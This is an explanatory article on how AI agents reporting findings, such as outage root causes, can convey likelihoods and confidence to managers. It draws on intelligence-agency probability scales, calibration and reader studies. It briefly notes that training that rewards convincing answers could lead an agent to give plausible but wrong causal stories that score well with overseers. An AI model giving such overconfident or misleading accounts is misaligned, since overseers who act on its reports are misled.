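# How AI systems should convey uncertainty to overseers who want narratives

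## What is the problem when an overseer asks an AI for a story?

AI systems now investigate events and report their findings to people who must act on them. These people usually want one connected account of what happened or what will happen, but the evidence often supports several accounts, some more probable than others. Intelligence analysts, weather forecasters and statisticians worked on how to convey this range of possibilities before AI researchers did. Here, an *overseer* is a person or body that checks an AI system's work or makes decisions based on its reports. A *narrative* is a causal explanation that connects events into one account of why something happened or what will follow.

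### A payment service fails overnight

Suppose a company's payment service stops at 2 a.m. and an automatic restart brings it back at 3. An engineer had changed the service's settings at 1 a.m., and its database was under unusually heavy load. An AI agent reads the logs and estimates a 60% probability that a faulty settings change caused the outage, 25% that database overload did, and 15% that something else did. These figures are *likelihoods*, stated probabilities that a claim is true or that an event will occur. A manager has a call with the company's bank at nine and asks the agent for "the reason".

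Engineers call this work root cause analysis, which *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) defines as identifying the originating fault behind a system failure. It is hard because one failure can spread across many components, so the most obvious symptom may appear far from the fault. AI agents already do this work, and *ARGUS* (2026) describes one that diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent's report puts the root cause near the top, where an on-call engineer will read it first, and the detailed evidence further down.

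The manager's request is reasonable because the right fix depends on the cause. Engineers might undo the change if it was at fault, or add database capacity if the database was. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 950 public incident reports for testing language models, describes the same order of work at cloud companies, where engineers diagnose the failure and then choose a fix that suits the diagnosis. A narrative also includes the mechanism, which three percentages leave out, and knowing the mechanism helps people see where to look and what else might break.

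An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, shows how useful it is to know the correct cause of a failure and how easily people can suspect a wrong one first. Cloudflare's network began to fail at about 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025) recounts in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the engineers at first suspected an attack that floods a network with traffic, because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page, which runs on somebody else's infrastructure, also went down, but that turned out to be a coincidence. A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software reads, and the larger file exceeded a limit in that software. Once the engineers knew this, they stopped the file from spreading and restored an older copy,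 and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

In the payment case, the probabilities and the single story both support undoing the change first, but they lead to different decisions about what to do next. Suppose that keeping a database engineer on call tonight costs $500, and that the engineer could prevent a second failure from overload, which would cost $20,000. Keeping the engineer on call is worth the money if the chance of such a failure exceeds 500/20,000, or 2.5%. If an overload last night would mean another tonight, the agent's probabilities imply a 25% chance, ten times that threshold, but a manager who has heard only about the configuration change will send the engineer home.

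### How the report can fail

The numbers themselves may be wrong. If the agent writes 90% for the configuration change when its evidence supports only 60%, the manager will stop looking too early, even if he reads carefully.

Readers can also misunderstand a correct estimate when it is put into words. The agent may write that the change "probably" caused the failure, meaning 60%, and the manager may take that as near certainty. Intelligence services have tried to prevent such misreadings with official vocabularies that tie each phrase to a range of percentages. People also hedge out of politeness as well as doubt, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out, and they hedge more when they speak to a manager. They also overstate their confidence in order to persuade. A manager whose staff do both has some reason to discount the agent's "probably", or to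 ignore it.

A report may also leave out probabilities altogether. The agent might write that a configuration change at 1 a.m. shortened a timeout, that payment requests began to fail and retry, that the retries overloaded the database, and that the service stopped an hour later. Each event may be in the logs. The account is clear and gives the manager something to tell the bank, but it omits the 40% likelihood that the change was not the cause. It also presents the heavy database load, which was evidence for a different cause, as a link in the chain that began with the change. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) describes verbal explanations of unexpected events as commonly taking this form, with one event causing the next, although the actual causal relations can form a complex graph. A chain is also less certain than its individual links. If each of four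 links has a 90% probability of holding given the links before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 66%.

This last failure seems the most troublesome of the three, since a reader gets no signal that anything is missing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* similarly reports that people catch obvious errors easily but miss false answers that sound convincing. It quotes computer scientist Dan Klein, who calls current systems "plausibility engines". Training that rewards convincing answers would push an agent toward plausible answers, whether or not they are true.

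### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes across many reports. About 70% of the claims to which an agent gives 70% should prove true. If the database turns out to have caused last night's failure, that does not make the agent's 60% for the configuration change a mistake, because claims given 60% should be false about four times in ten. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, notes that a single probability forecast is generally difficult to verify. The manager therefore cannot tell from one report whether the agent is calibrated, though a review board that reads a hundred such reports a year can.

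*Discrimination* is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the average level of confidence. One common measure is the chance that the AI gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5.

An adviser can have the first property and entirely lack the second. Suppose 100 failures each followed a configuration change, and the change caused 60 of them. For each failure, three advisers state the probability that the change caused it, and the manager undoes the change whenever that figure is above 50%.

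| Adviser | Stated likelihood that the change did it | How often it did | Calibrated | Discrimination | Right decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% every time | 60 of 100 | Yes | 0.50 | 60 |
| B | 90% in 50 cases, 30% in the other 50 | 45 of 50, 15 of 50 | Yes | 0.81 | 80 |
| C | 99% in the same 50 cases, 80% in the other 50 | 45 of 50, 15 of 50 | No | 0.81 | 60 |

Adviser A is perfectly calibrated but no help. Anyone who knows the base rate, the share of such failures that configuration changes cause, could write A's reports without opening a log file. A manager who doesn't know the base rate learns it from the first report and nothing more from the next ninety-nine. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same adviser as a confidence estimator for language models that always returned the overall average. It had a calibration error of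 0.00 and a discrimination of 0.50. Weather forecasters call this kind of forecast climatology, meaning the long-run average for the place and season.

Adviser C separates the cases exactly as well as B does, but its figures are too high. This is the opposite of A's defect and much easier to repair. An overseer with a record of past reports can learn that C's 99% means 90% and its 80% means 30%, and after that correction C is as good as B. No correction helps with A, because its reports don't distinguish one failure from another. The manager can't tell from a calibrated 60% whether the agentLhas studied last night's logs or only repeated the average.

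### Overreliance

*Overreliance* means following an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the word refers to behaviour, not a feeling. A manager who distrusts the agent but acts on its wrong answer because they are in a hurry has overrelied on it.

Suppose the agent names a single cause after each of 100 failures and is right 60 times. The manager accepts 48 of the 60 correct answers and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. His overreliance rate is 75%, the share of wrong answers he accepts. His underreliance rate is 20%, because he rejects 12 of the 60 correct answers. Neither rate can be calculated from his 78 agreements alone. For much the same reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against using agreement with an AI as the sole measure of reliance.

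The definition fits a report that names one cause better than one that gives probabilities. If a manager undoes the change because it is 60% likely to be the cause, and finds the next day that the database caused the problem, his decision was still sensible. It would have been a mistake to treat 60% as 100% and close the investigation.

### Forecasts and causal explanations

The table assumed that somebody eventually found out whether the configuration change caused the failure. That assumption is usually safe for a forecast. If an AI says there is a 30% chance that the service will fail again tonight, people will know by morning whether it did, and after enough nights they can compare the stated probabilities with what happened. But they may never find out whether the configuration change caused the earlier failure.

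Missing data is only part of the difference. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) separates four questions about an individual case, all of which apply to the payment service. The forecasting question is whether the service will fail, given that the change is live. The backcasting question is whether somebody changed the configuration, given that the service failed. The decision question is whether to make the change at all, which requires two forecasts, one with the change and one without. Each of these three questions concerns an unknown event, and suitable data can in principle supply a probability for it. The attribution question is whether the service failed *because* of the change, given that the change went live and the service failed. Both events are already known, so the uncertainty is about the relation between them.

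Courts often attribute harm by considering whether it would have happened "but for" the act. For the payment service, this means comparing last night with the same night without the configuration change, which nobody can observe. Even excellent data therefore leave uncertainty about the cause, which *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) expresses as a range for the "probability of causation". Suppose that the company assigned configuration changes to nights at random for years, and learned that the service fails on 20 nights in 100 with a change and on 10 in 100 without one. Of every 100 nights with a change, then, 10 would have failed anyway. If those 10 are all among the 20 that did fail, the change caused half of the failures, and the probability that it caused any particular one is 50%. If the change instead prevented those 10 failures and caused 20 others, the probability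 is 100%. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, or anything in between, and running it for longer would not help.

The phrase "the reason" also implies a single cause, when there may be several. On Prince's account, Cloudflare's outage would probably not have occurred if any one of three things had been absent: the change in permissions, a database query that did not allow for it, and a size limit in the bot-detection software. Each therefore passes the "but for" test. In the payment case, the change may have done harm only because the database was busy. The agent's split of 60, 25 and 15 leaves out that possibility because it treats the causes as exclusive. *Why ask Why?*, a working paper on causal inference in statistics and economics, accepts that it is not generally possible to define the causes of a particular outcome, but defends searching for them as a way to generate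 hypotheses and check models. The manager's question likewise seems a good one to start from, even where it has no single answer.

This affects how people can check an agent's reports, and therefore how they should reward them. A company can score forecasts against events, but it can often judge explanations only by an account someone wrote later or by whether the manager is satisfied. An agent can do well by either standard while naming the wrong cause. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misidentify the cause and still score highly on their benchmark, which measures how similar the model's text is to the cause that engineers recorded.

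One partial solution is to test what an explanation implies. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) does this for explanations of why language models behave as they do. Such explanations are often compelling, and nobody can check them directly because the true causes are usually unknown. But if a model misdescribed a piece of code because the parameter names misled it, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and anyone can test that. The paper grades predictions against the measured results of such edits and does not treat the explanations themselves as ground truth.

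The method depends on choosing predictions that rival stories do not share. If the manager undoes the configuration change and the next night passes without a failure, that fits the configuration story, but it fits an overloaded database just as well if fewer customers happened to pay that night. Software engineers have an advantage over doctors and courts because they can often build a copy of the system and break it on purpose. The agent could back its 60% by predicting that the change will bring down a test copy under light load, and that a copy without the change will survive last night's load. If database overload alone caused the failure, both predictions should turn out wrong, and the engineers could have the results the same day.

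## How do intelligence services put uncertainty into words?

In the 1950s, intelligence services began developing *estimative language*, a fixed vocabulary for stating how likely a judgement is to be true. The United States and the United Kingdom now publish such vocabularies, and both have analysts report separately how good the basis for a judgement is.

### Kent's table of odds

In March 1951 the US Office of National Estimates, which wrote intelligence forecasts for senior officials, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the office's board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower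 odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%. The shared wording had hidden their disagreement about whether an attack was more likely than not.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign odds to each expression. They first attached numbers to eleven phrases, but the evidence was never good enough for such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and made five bands. "Almost certain" meant 87 to 99%, "probable" 63 to 87%, "chances about even" 40 to 60%, "probably not" 20 to 40%, and "almost certainly not" 2 to 12%. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and writers could no longer strengthen or weaken it, as in "serious possibility."

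Kent saw a problem with the lower half of his own table. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but a reader who sees "improbable" will probably dismiss it. He advised using a few more words in such cases. The payment agent's 25% estimate for database overload is one such case.

Some colleagues resisted the table. Kent called them "poets" and himself a "mathematician". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended odds however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. After Foster left, Kent stopped pressing for an agreed vocabulary and settled for converting colleagues one at a time, while synonyms such as "we believe" and "we doubt" gradually came into use.

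### The 1976 trial of percentages

Military analysts took to Kent's vocabulary more readily. Marchio (2014) recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US armed forces, printed his table inside the cover of its estimates. Some of its readers wanted to go further. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, complained repeatedly about phrases like "it is believed", and General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in May 1976, asked why analysts could not give percentages if weather forecasters could.

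In January 1976 the agency began marking judgements in some of its reports with a percentage for the chance that the judgement was valid and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the source material. At the end of the trial it asked 750 readers of its short notices what they thought, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, which they felt made briefings based on the reports more credible, but few liked the letters. Respondents found expressions of uncertainty most useful in reports on current events and least useful in background reference material. That July the agency dropped the letters and extended percentages to all major judgements in the notices.

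Analysts had more doubts, and several warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's hunch justified. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, told Marchio that the numbers did not always work well, partly because some analysts had too little training and the agency did not consistently track the accuracy of its judgements.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive record of why it ended, but he gives most weight to the departure of its sponsors. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Demand elsewhere was also weak. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for another study cited the numerical scales as an example to follow.

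The trial therefore shows that some readers of military intelligence will accept numbers and even prefer them. It is weak evidence for anything more, since only 17% of the readers replied and the survey asked for their opinions but didn't test whether they made better decisions. The greatest waste seems to be that the agency didn't track accuracy. An overseer can check a record of percentages for calibration and discrimination, but the agency did the work of producing the percentages and missed most of that benefit.

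### The US and UK scales

The US government returned to the problem after its agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, issued a directive called ICD 203 in 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) replaced it and is still the basis of the current rules. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick that British analysts use. The US and British scales both divide probability into seven bands.

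| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| None | None | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | None | None |
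| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The scales agree closely in the upper half and differ most just below the middle. A judgement of 42% is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and the two phrases leave rather different impressions. The American "unlikely" also covers 25 percentage points, while the British "unlikely" covers 10. "Realistic possibility" closely resembles the "serious possibility" that Kent banned. Publishing the ranges removes the ambiguity only for readers who know them.

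The British bands leave gaps, for example between 20% and 25%. The government's guidance doesn't explain them, but they may be there so that any estimate rounded to the nearest 5%, except 50%, falls inside a single band. The American bands share their edges, so a judgement of exactly 20% could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British gaps make sense for estimates that are only approximate. They are more awkward for a calculated figure such as 22%, which the analyst has to round up or down before choosing a word.

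The lack of a British term for 50% matters more. An American analyst can report that the evidence is evenly balanced, while a British analyst who thinks so must tilt the estimate towards "realistic possibility" or "likely". This may push analysts to make up their minds, but it makes the report less accurate when the evidence is balanced.

The UK government prefers words for much the same reason as the DIA's analysts. It says that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and that a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. It also argues that a fixed scale makes analysts decide how likely something is instead of writing only that it "might happen". Experiments on readers can test how they understand the words and whether numbers would serve them better.

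Even a reader who knows the scale loses some information. If the agent says "unlikely", the manager in the payment case knows enough to keep the database engineer on call, because the term's range starts at 20% in the US scheme and 25% in the British one, far above his 2.5% threshold. But if the engineer cost $6,000 instead of $500, the threshold would be 30%, which is inside both ranges, and the manager would need the agent's actual figure.

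### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The agent's 60% for the settings change might be based on a complete set of logs, or on only half of them, with the other half still to be recovered. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but the manager has more reason to wait in the second. *Analytic confidence* is how sound the basis for a likelihood judgement is, given the sources, the reasoning and the subject.

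ODNI does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. For example, a hurried reader may take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is almost out of the question. Senior officials had complained of this kind of confusion. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state the two separately in material for the president's daily briefing, and the rule entered the directive two years later.

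In Britain, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering three categories: the sources ("information base"), how thoroughly the analysts examined what they had ("analytical rigour"), and the subject itself, including how fast the situation is changing ("complexity and volatility"). They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. This statement is probably more useful than the rating, because a manager who reads "we are missing the database logs from 1 to 2 a.m." knows what to ask for, which he can't learn from "moderate confidence" alone.

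Critics inside the US system object that nobody properly defined the levels. A National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024, with information up to April 2019, traces how agencies came to use them differently. Most agreed on high, moderate and low. All gave the most weight to source quality, but some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving the analyst. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" for most reports. A rating that rarely changes has the same defect as the adviser who gave 60% every time. The paper's four options are to improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or leave it alone.

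The 2015 directive lists factors that confidence may rest on, including the quantity and quality of sources, but it has no test for telling high confidence from moderate. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the main US estimates, does describe each level in a text box that Marchio reproduces. High confidence, for instance, generally means good information or a question that permits a solid judgement. These descriptions help, but two careful analysts could still apply them differently.

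One reply to the critics is that "confidence" combines several ideas, each of which is clear enough on its own. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, separate the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable analysts could hold, and how much new information would change a judgement. These can vary independently. For example, analysts might have excellent evidence and still disagree about what it means. The published version, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), reports that each idea separately affected how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another experiment, people with no experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts. These results suggest that readers and writers can use the distinctions, but they don't justify a single high, moderate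 or low rating, which blends all three.

Responsiveness to new information is the most helpful idea for deciding what to do. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, President Obama heard estimates ranging from 30 or 40% up to 95% that bin Laden was there, and found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that advisers can always condense such a range into a single figure, and that confidence should then indicate how far new information might move it. Suppose the missing payment logs will arrive at noon and are equally likely to raise the agent's 60% to 100% or lower it to 20%. The manager should then put off any costly step that can wait until noon. If the logs could move the figure only to 58% or 62%, he would gain very little by waiting.

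This reading also explains why some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. The two are separate quantities, but a very high likelihood leaves little room for low confidence. The university's paper gives the example of analysts who call an invasion almost certain but declare low confidence in that judgement. If an adviser is consistent, their present estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing new evidence, each weighted by its chance. An estimate of 97% can therefore have at most a 6% chance of falling to 50%, even if it rises to 100% in every other case (0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 100% = 97%). An adviser who sees more than a 6% chance of falling to 50% or below should already be below 97%.

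### Alternatives and the main message

The vocabulary is only a small part of ICD 203, and several of its other standards are more relevant to the manager who wants one story. Under these standards, analysts should put a clear main message at the top of a report, and if the report contains several judgements, the message should draw on all of them together. Analysts should not avoid a difficult judgement merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. ODNI thus accepts that busy readers want a leading account.

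These analysts should also assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have serious effects. They should state any assumption that the argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information, and explain what would follow if it were false. They should name *indicators*, developments that would change the judgement if detected. In the payment case, another failure after engineers undid the settings change would be an indicator of database overload.

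These standards describe a good report well, and they also suit an AI adviser. Their weakness is that ODNI requires the main message to come first but doesn't require the alternatives to appear early. An analyst can comply by discussing them on page four, and a manager who stops after the first paragraph will still come away with a single story.

Later amendments have not changed the bands or the reporting standards. One gave more independence to the ombuds, an official who handles complaints about bias and political pressure in analysis. It is dated 21 January 2022, which must be a mistake, because it cites a memorandum from that August. Another requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive but carried a notice that all intelligence policies were under review.

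### Whether analysts use the scales

Before the directive, analysts rarely wrote as Kent had hoped. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) summarises a review of 379 US estimates from 1964 to 1994. Of these, 4% expressed uncertainty numerically, and 18% gave no assessment of uncertainty for the outcome they forecast. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) found that "will" was the most common of 50 words in the main judgements from the 1950s onwards, appearing more than 700 times.

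Dhami also tested the vocabulary of 26 analysts at one British intelligence organisation. She showed them eleven circles, each with a different share coloured black, from none to all, and asked them to describe in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. The analysts used 145 different phrases in total. They used "possible" for everything from 10% to 60%. No analyst wrote "realistic possibility", which at the time covered a quarter of the British scale, or "roughly even chance", the American term for the middle. An earlier study of 119 CIA analysts found a similar spread, with 170 phrases, although each analyst used their own phrases fairly consistently.

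This shows which words come naturally to analysts, which is a good reason to give them a common scale. It does not show that they ignore a scale when they write reports, because Dhami asked them to use their own words, and to describe pointers rather than foreign governments. The British scale has also changed since then, and "realistic possibility" now covers only 40% to just under 50%. The UK government says academic research informed its choice of terms and ranges.

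There is less evidence about actual reports written under the directive. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework, and calls it "restrictive and cumbersome". In this account, analysts mostly just wrote "likely" or "unlikely", and shared many of their best insights in a quick email or phone call. The former analyst recommends four bands instead of seven, partly because seven seem to require forecasts accurate to within five percentage points.

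That last complaint overstates the demand, because only the two end bands of the US scale are that narrow. "Likely" and "unlikely" each span 25 points, so an analyst who uses just those two words may be following the scale without thinking about it. The narrow end bands are also useful, because a 5% chance is five times a 1% chance. If the lowest band of a four-band scale ran from 0 to 25%, the manager could not tell from the word whether the risk of a second failure was above or below his 2.5% threshold.

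Dhami draws nearly the opposite lesson from her results. Her analysts used about ten phrases each, so she suggests more bands, of equal width. A longer scale would carry more information if human writers applied it, but in the former analyst's experience they don't. Software can easily look up the right band every time, which removes most of the writer's reason for a shorter scale, but readers would still have to remember the bands.

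### Citing material from AI

US intelligence agencies now have rules for citing AI-generated material. On 2 December 2024 ODNI issued a new version of ICS 206-01, its standard for open sources, which covers the citation of AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. The previous version, from 2017, did not mention AI. According to Pangea Research, the new rules treat an AI tool like any other source, so the reader needs enough detail to judge how far to trust it. For a generative model, this includes the version and the prompt, because a different prompt can produce a different answer. For a system that identifies objects in images, it includes the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst applied.

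Such a citation helps a reader reproduce the result and spot an unsuitable tool. But an accuracy rate is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong. The standard also assumes that a human analyst weighs the AI's output and chooses the estimative word before anything reaches the decision-maker. The payment agent writes directly to the manager, so it has to weigh its own output and choose the word itself.

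## Do readers take probability words as the writer meant them?

Readers often take a probability word to mean something quite different from what the writer meant. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the chiefs agreed among themselves on a chance of about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report expected people to understand "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant favourable odds.

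Official scales are supposed to prevent such mistakes. Since 2009, several experiments have tested whether they do by asking readers what number they think the writer meant.

### Readers of climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a scale much like those of the intelligence services. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report to 223 people at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. For each sentence, readers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the authors intended, and the lowest and highest probabilities the authors might have meant. One group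 had no guide, and another could open the panel's translation table at any time. Two more groups saw a range beside each phrase. One saw the panel's own range, and the other saw a narrower range inside it.

Among readers who saw sentences without numbers, with or without the table, 53% of best estimates fell outside the panel's range, compared with 41% when the sentences included numbers. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them, which is still too high.

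The wording of the sentences may explain some of this. The researchers rewrote four of them to balance the phrases, and in one of the new versions it was "unlikely" that there had *not* been significant warming. A reader who lost track of the negatives could easily answer at the wrong end of the slider. But only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences had this problem, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

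*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same result outside Illinois, in a similar test across 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) gives the figures, from almost 11,000 responses, in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. When readers had only a link to the table, 19% of their estimates for "very likely" were in the right range, compared with 37% when the sentence included the range. For "very unlikely" the share rose from 16% to 32%. The milder words improved less, with "likely" rising from 38% to 48% and "unlikely" from 37% to 43%. Including the range therefore roughly doubled the share of correct estimates for the two extreme phrases, but about two-thirds of those estimates still fell outside the right range.

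Some of the panel's authors saw no reason for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one of them, N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, as saying that officials from 195 countries had understood the wording and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because people who misread a word don't know they have anything to object to. Budescu, Broomell and Por describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone else understands the words as they do.

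### Readers of intelligence reports

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran the corresponding test on the US intelligence scale in ICD 203. They gave 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from real US intelligence reports. One group saw the words alone. The others could click a link to the full table, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets in the sentence.

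Their main measure was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 53%. Average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the pop-up note and 66% with brackets. The 66% is an average degree of agreement, not the share of readers who understood. The measure also somewhat penalises narrow ranges. A reader who takes "roughly even chance" to mean 48 to 52% scores only 40% against the official 45 to 55%, although the reader's whole range lies inside the official one.

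The share of best estimates inside the official range is easier to interpret. It was 59% with words alone, about 65% with the table or the note, and 82% with brackets.

The table did so little partly because many people never opened it. Only 47% of those who had the link clicked it, and those who did clicked it for an average of two of the eight sentences. About as many people used the pop-up note, but they used it for more of the sentences. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the average overlap was only 44% for the table and 49% for the note.

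In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) asked whether the words were needed. They used NATO's scale, in which "likely" means 60 to 90% and "unlikely" means 10 to 40%. Each of 1,202 people in Canada and the United States read one forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half of them would survive, or that half would die, as a word, a word with its numerical range, or a range alone. Everyone saw the scale beforehand, but half of the word-only group saw it without numbers.

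Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those given only a word made a best estimate inside the official range, compared with 69% of those given only the range and 69% of those given both. Adding a word to the range made no measurable difference. Readers given only words hardly distinguished between them, with a median estimate close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely".

People who answered between 49% and 51% accounted for much of this. They made up 37% of the word-only group and 6% of the range-only group. Without them, the medians for both words fell in the correct ranges. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people cannot turn a probability word into a number. Another possible reason is that the forecast was about *half* of the civilians, and word-only readers saw no other proportion in the sentence. The 40% may therefore be too low for ordinary reports, and other forecasts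 would make a better test.

All four experiments point the same way. The table shows the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range.

| Experiment | Scale | Word in the sentence | Word and range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues (2009) | IPCC | 47% | 59% |
| Budescu and colleagues (2014) | IPCC | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues | US intelligence | 64% | 82% |
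| Mandel and Irwin | NATO | 40% | 69% |

Except for some in the 2009 experiment, the readers counted in the "word" column could look up the scale or had just seen it. The rows are not comparable, because a wide range is easier to hit. NATO's "likely" covers 30 percentage points, and the IPCC's "very likely" covers 10.

### A scale built from readers' own usage

If readers keep to their own meanings, an organisation could build its scale from those meanings. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Their better method draws a curve for each phrase, showing how well people think the phrase fits each probability. It then assigns each phrase the range of probabilities where its curve is the highest.

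Researchers used the answers of about 350 Americans to set new ranges for probability words, with "very likely" starting at 75% and "very unlikely" ending at 15%. They then compared these ranges with the estimates British and Australian readers had given when interpreting the IPCC's sentences. Between 40% and 50% of those estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's own ranges, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table of them.

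Ho and colleagues' test on intelligence analysts overstates the advantage of their new scale over the US one. They built the scale from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British ones, whose readings fitted it 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the British scale then in use. Much of the US shortfall came from the two ends of the scale. According to the paper's supplement, no analyst's reading of "remote chance" fell within the official 1 to 5%, and only 12% of readings of "almost certain" fell within 95 to 99%. The Canadian analysts had rated probabilities in steps of ten, and the British analysts did a similar task. Neither range contains a multiple of ten, so analysts could hardly have agreed with the US scale there. In a shorter comparison without those two phrases, the US scale scored 81% and the new one 79%.

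Wintle and colleagues also asked 809 of their participants what each phrase meant to them outside any report. The answers matched the US scale fairly well, except that people took the end phrases to be less extreme. This suggests that redrawing the US ranges to match usage would help little. It would also widen the ranges at the ends, where the manager in the payment case needs narrow ones.

### What shifts the meaning of a word

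A scale gives each word one range, but readers interpret the word differently depending on the situation. The review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reports that "possible" spans 63 percentage points for some physicians, and that people disagree even about what "certain" and "impossible" mean.

Severity matters partly because people soften bad news. If a friend's shares have a 50% chance of losing value, people who only want to inform the friend tend to call the loss "evenly probable". People who want to spare the friend's feelings are more likely than they are to call it "a small probability". This softening can lead listeners to judge a severe event less probable than a mild one. An agent that reports a serious fault to a manager can also be misread, even if it never softens bad news, because the manager may expect it to.

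Readers' interpretations of probability words also depend on how common they think the event is. A manager who believes that settings changes cause most outages may take "likely" to mean a higher probability than one who believes they rarely do. Training doesn't seem to remove such effects. Wintle and colleagues cite an older study of weather forecasters, who learn to attach fixed numbers to phrases. Their interpretations varied as much as other people's when the context changed.

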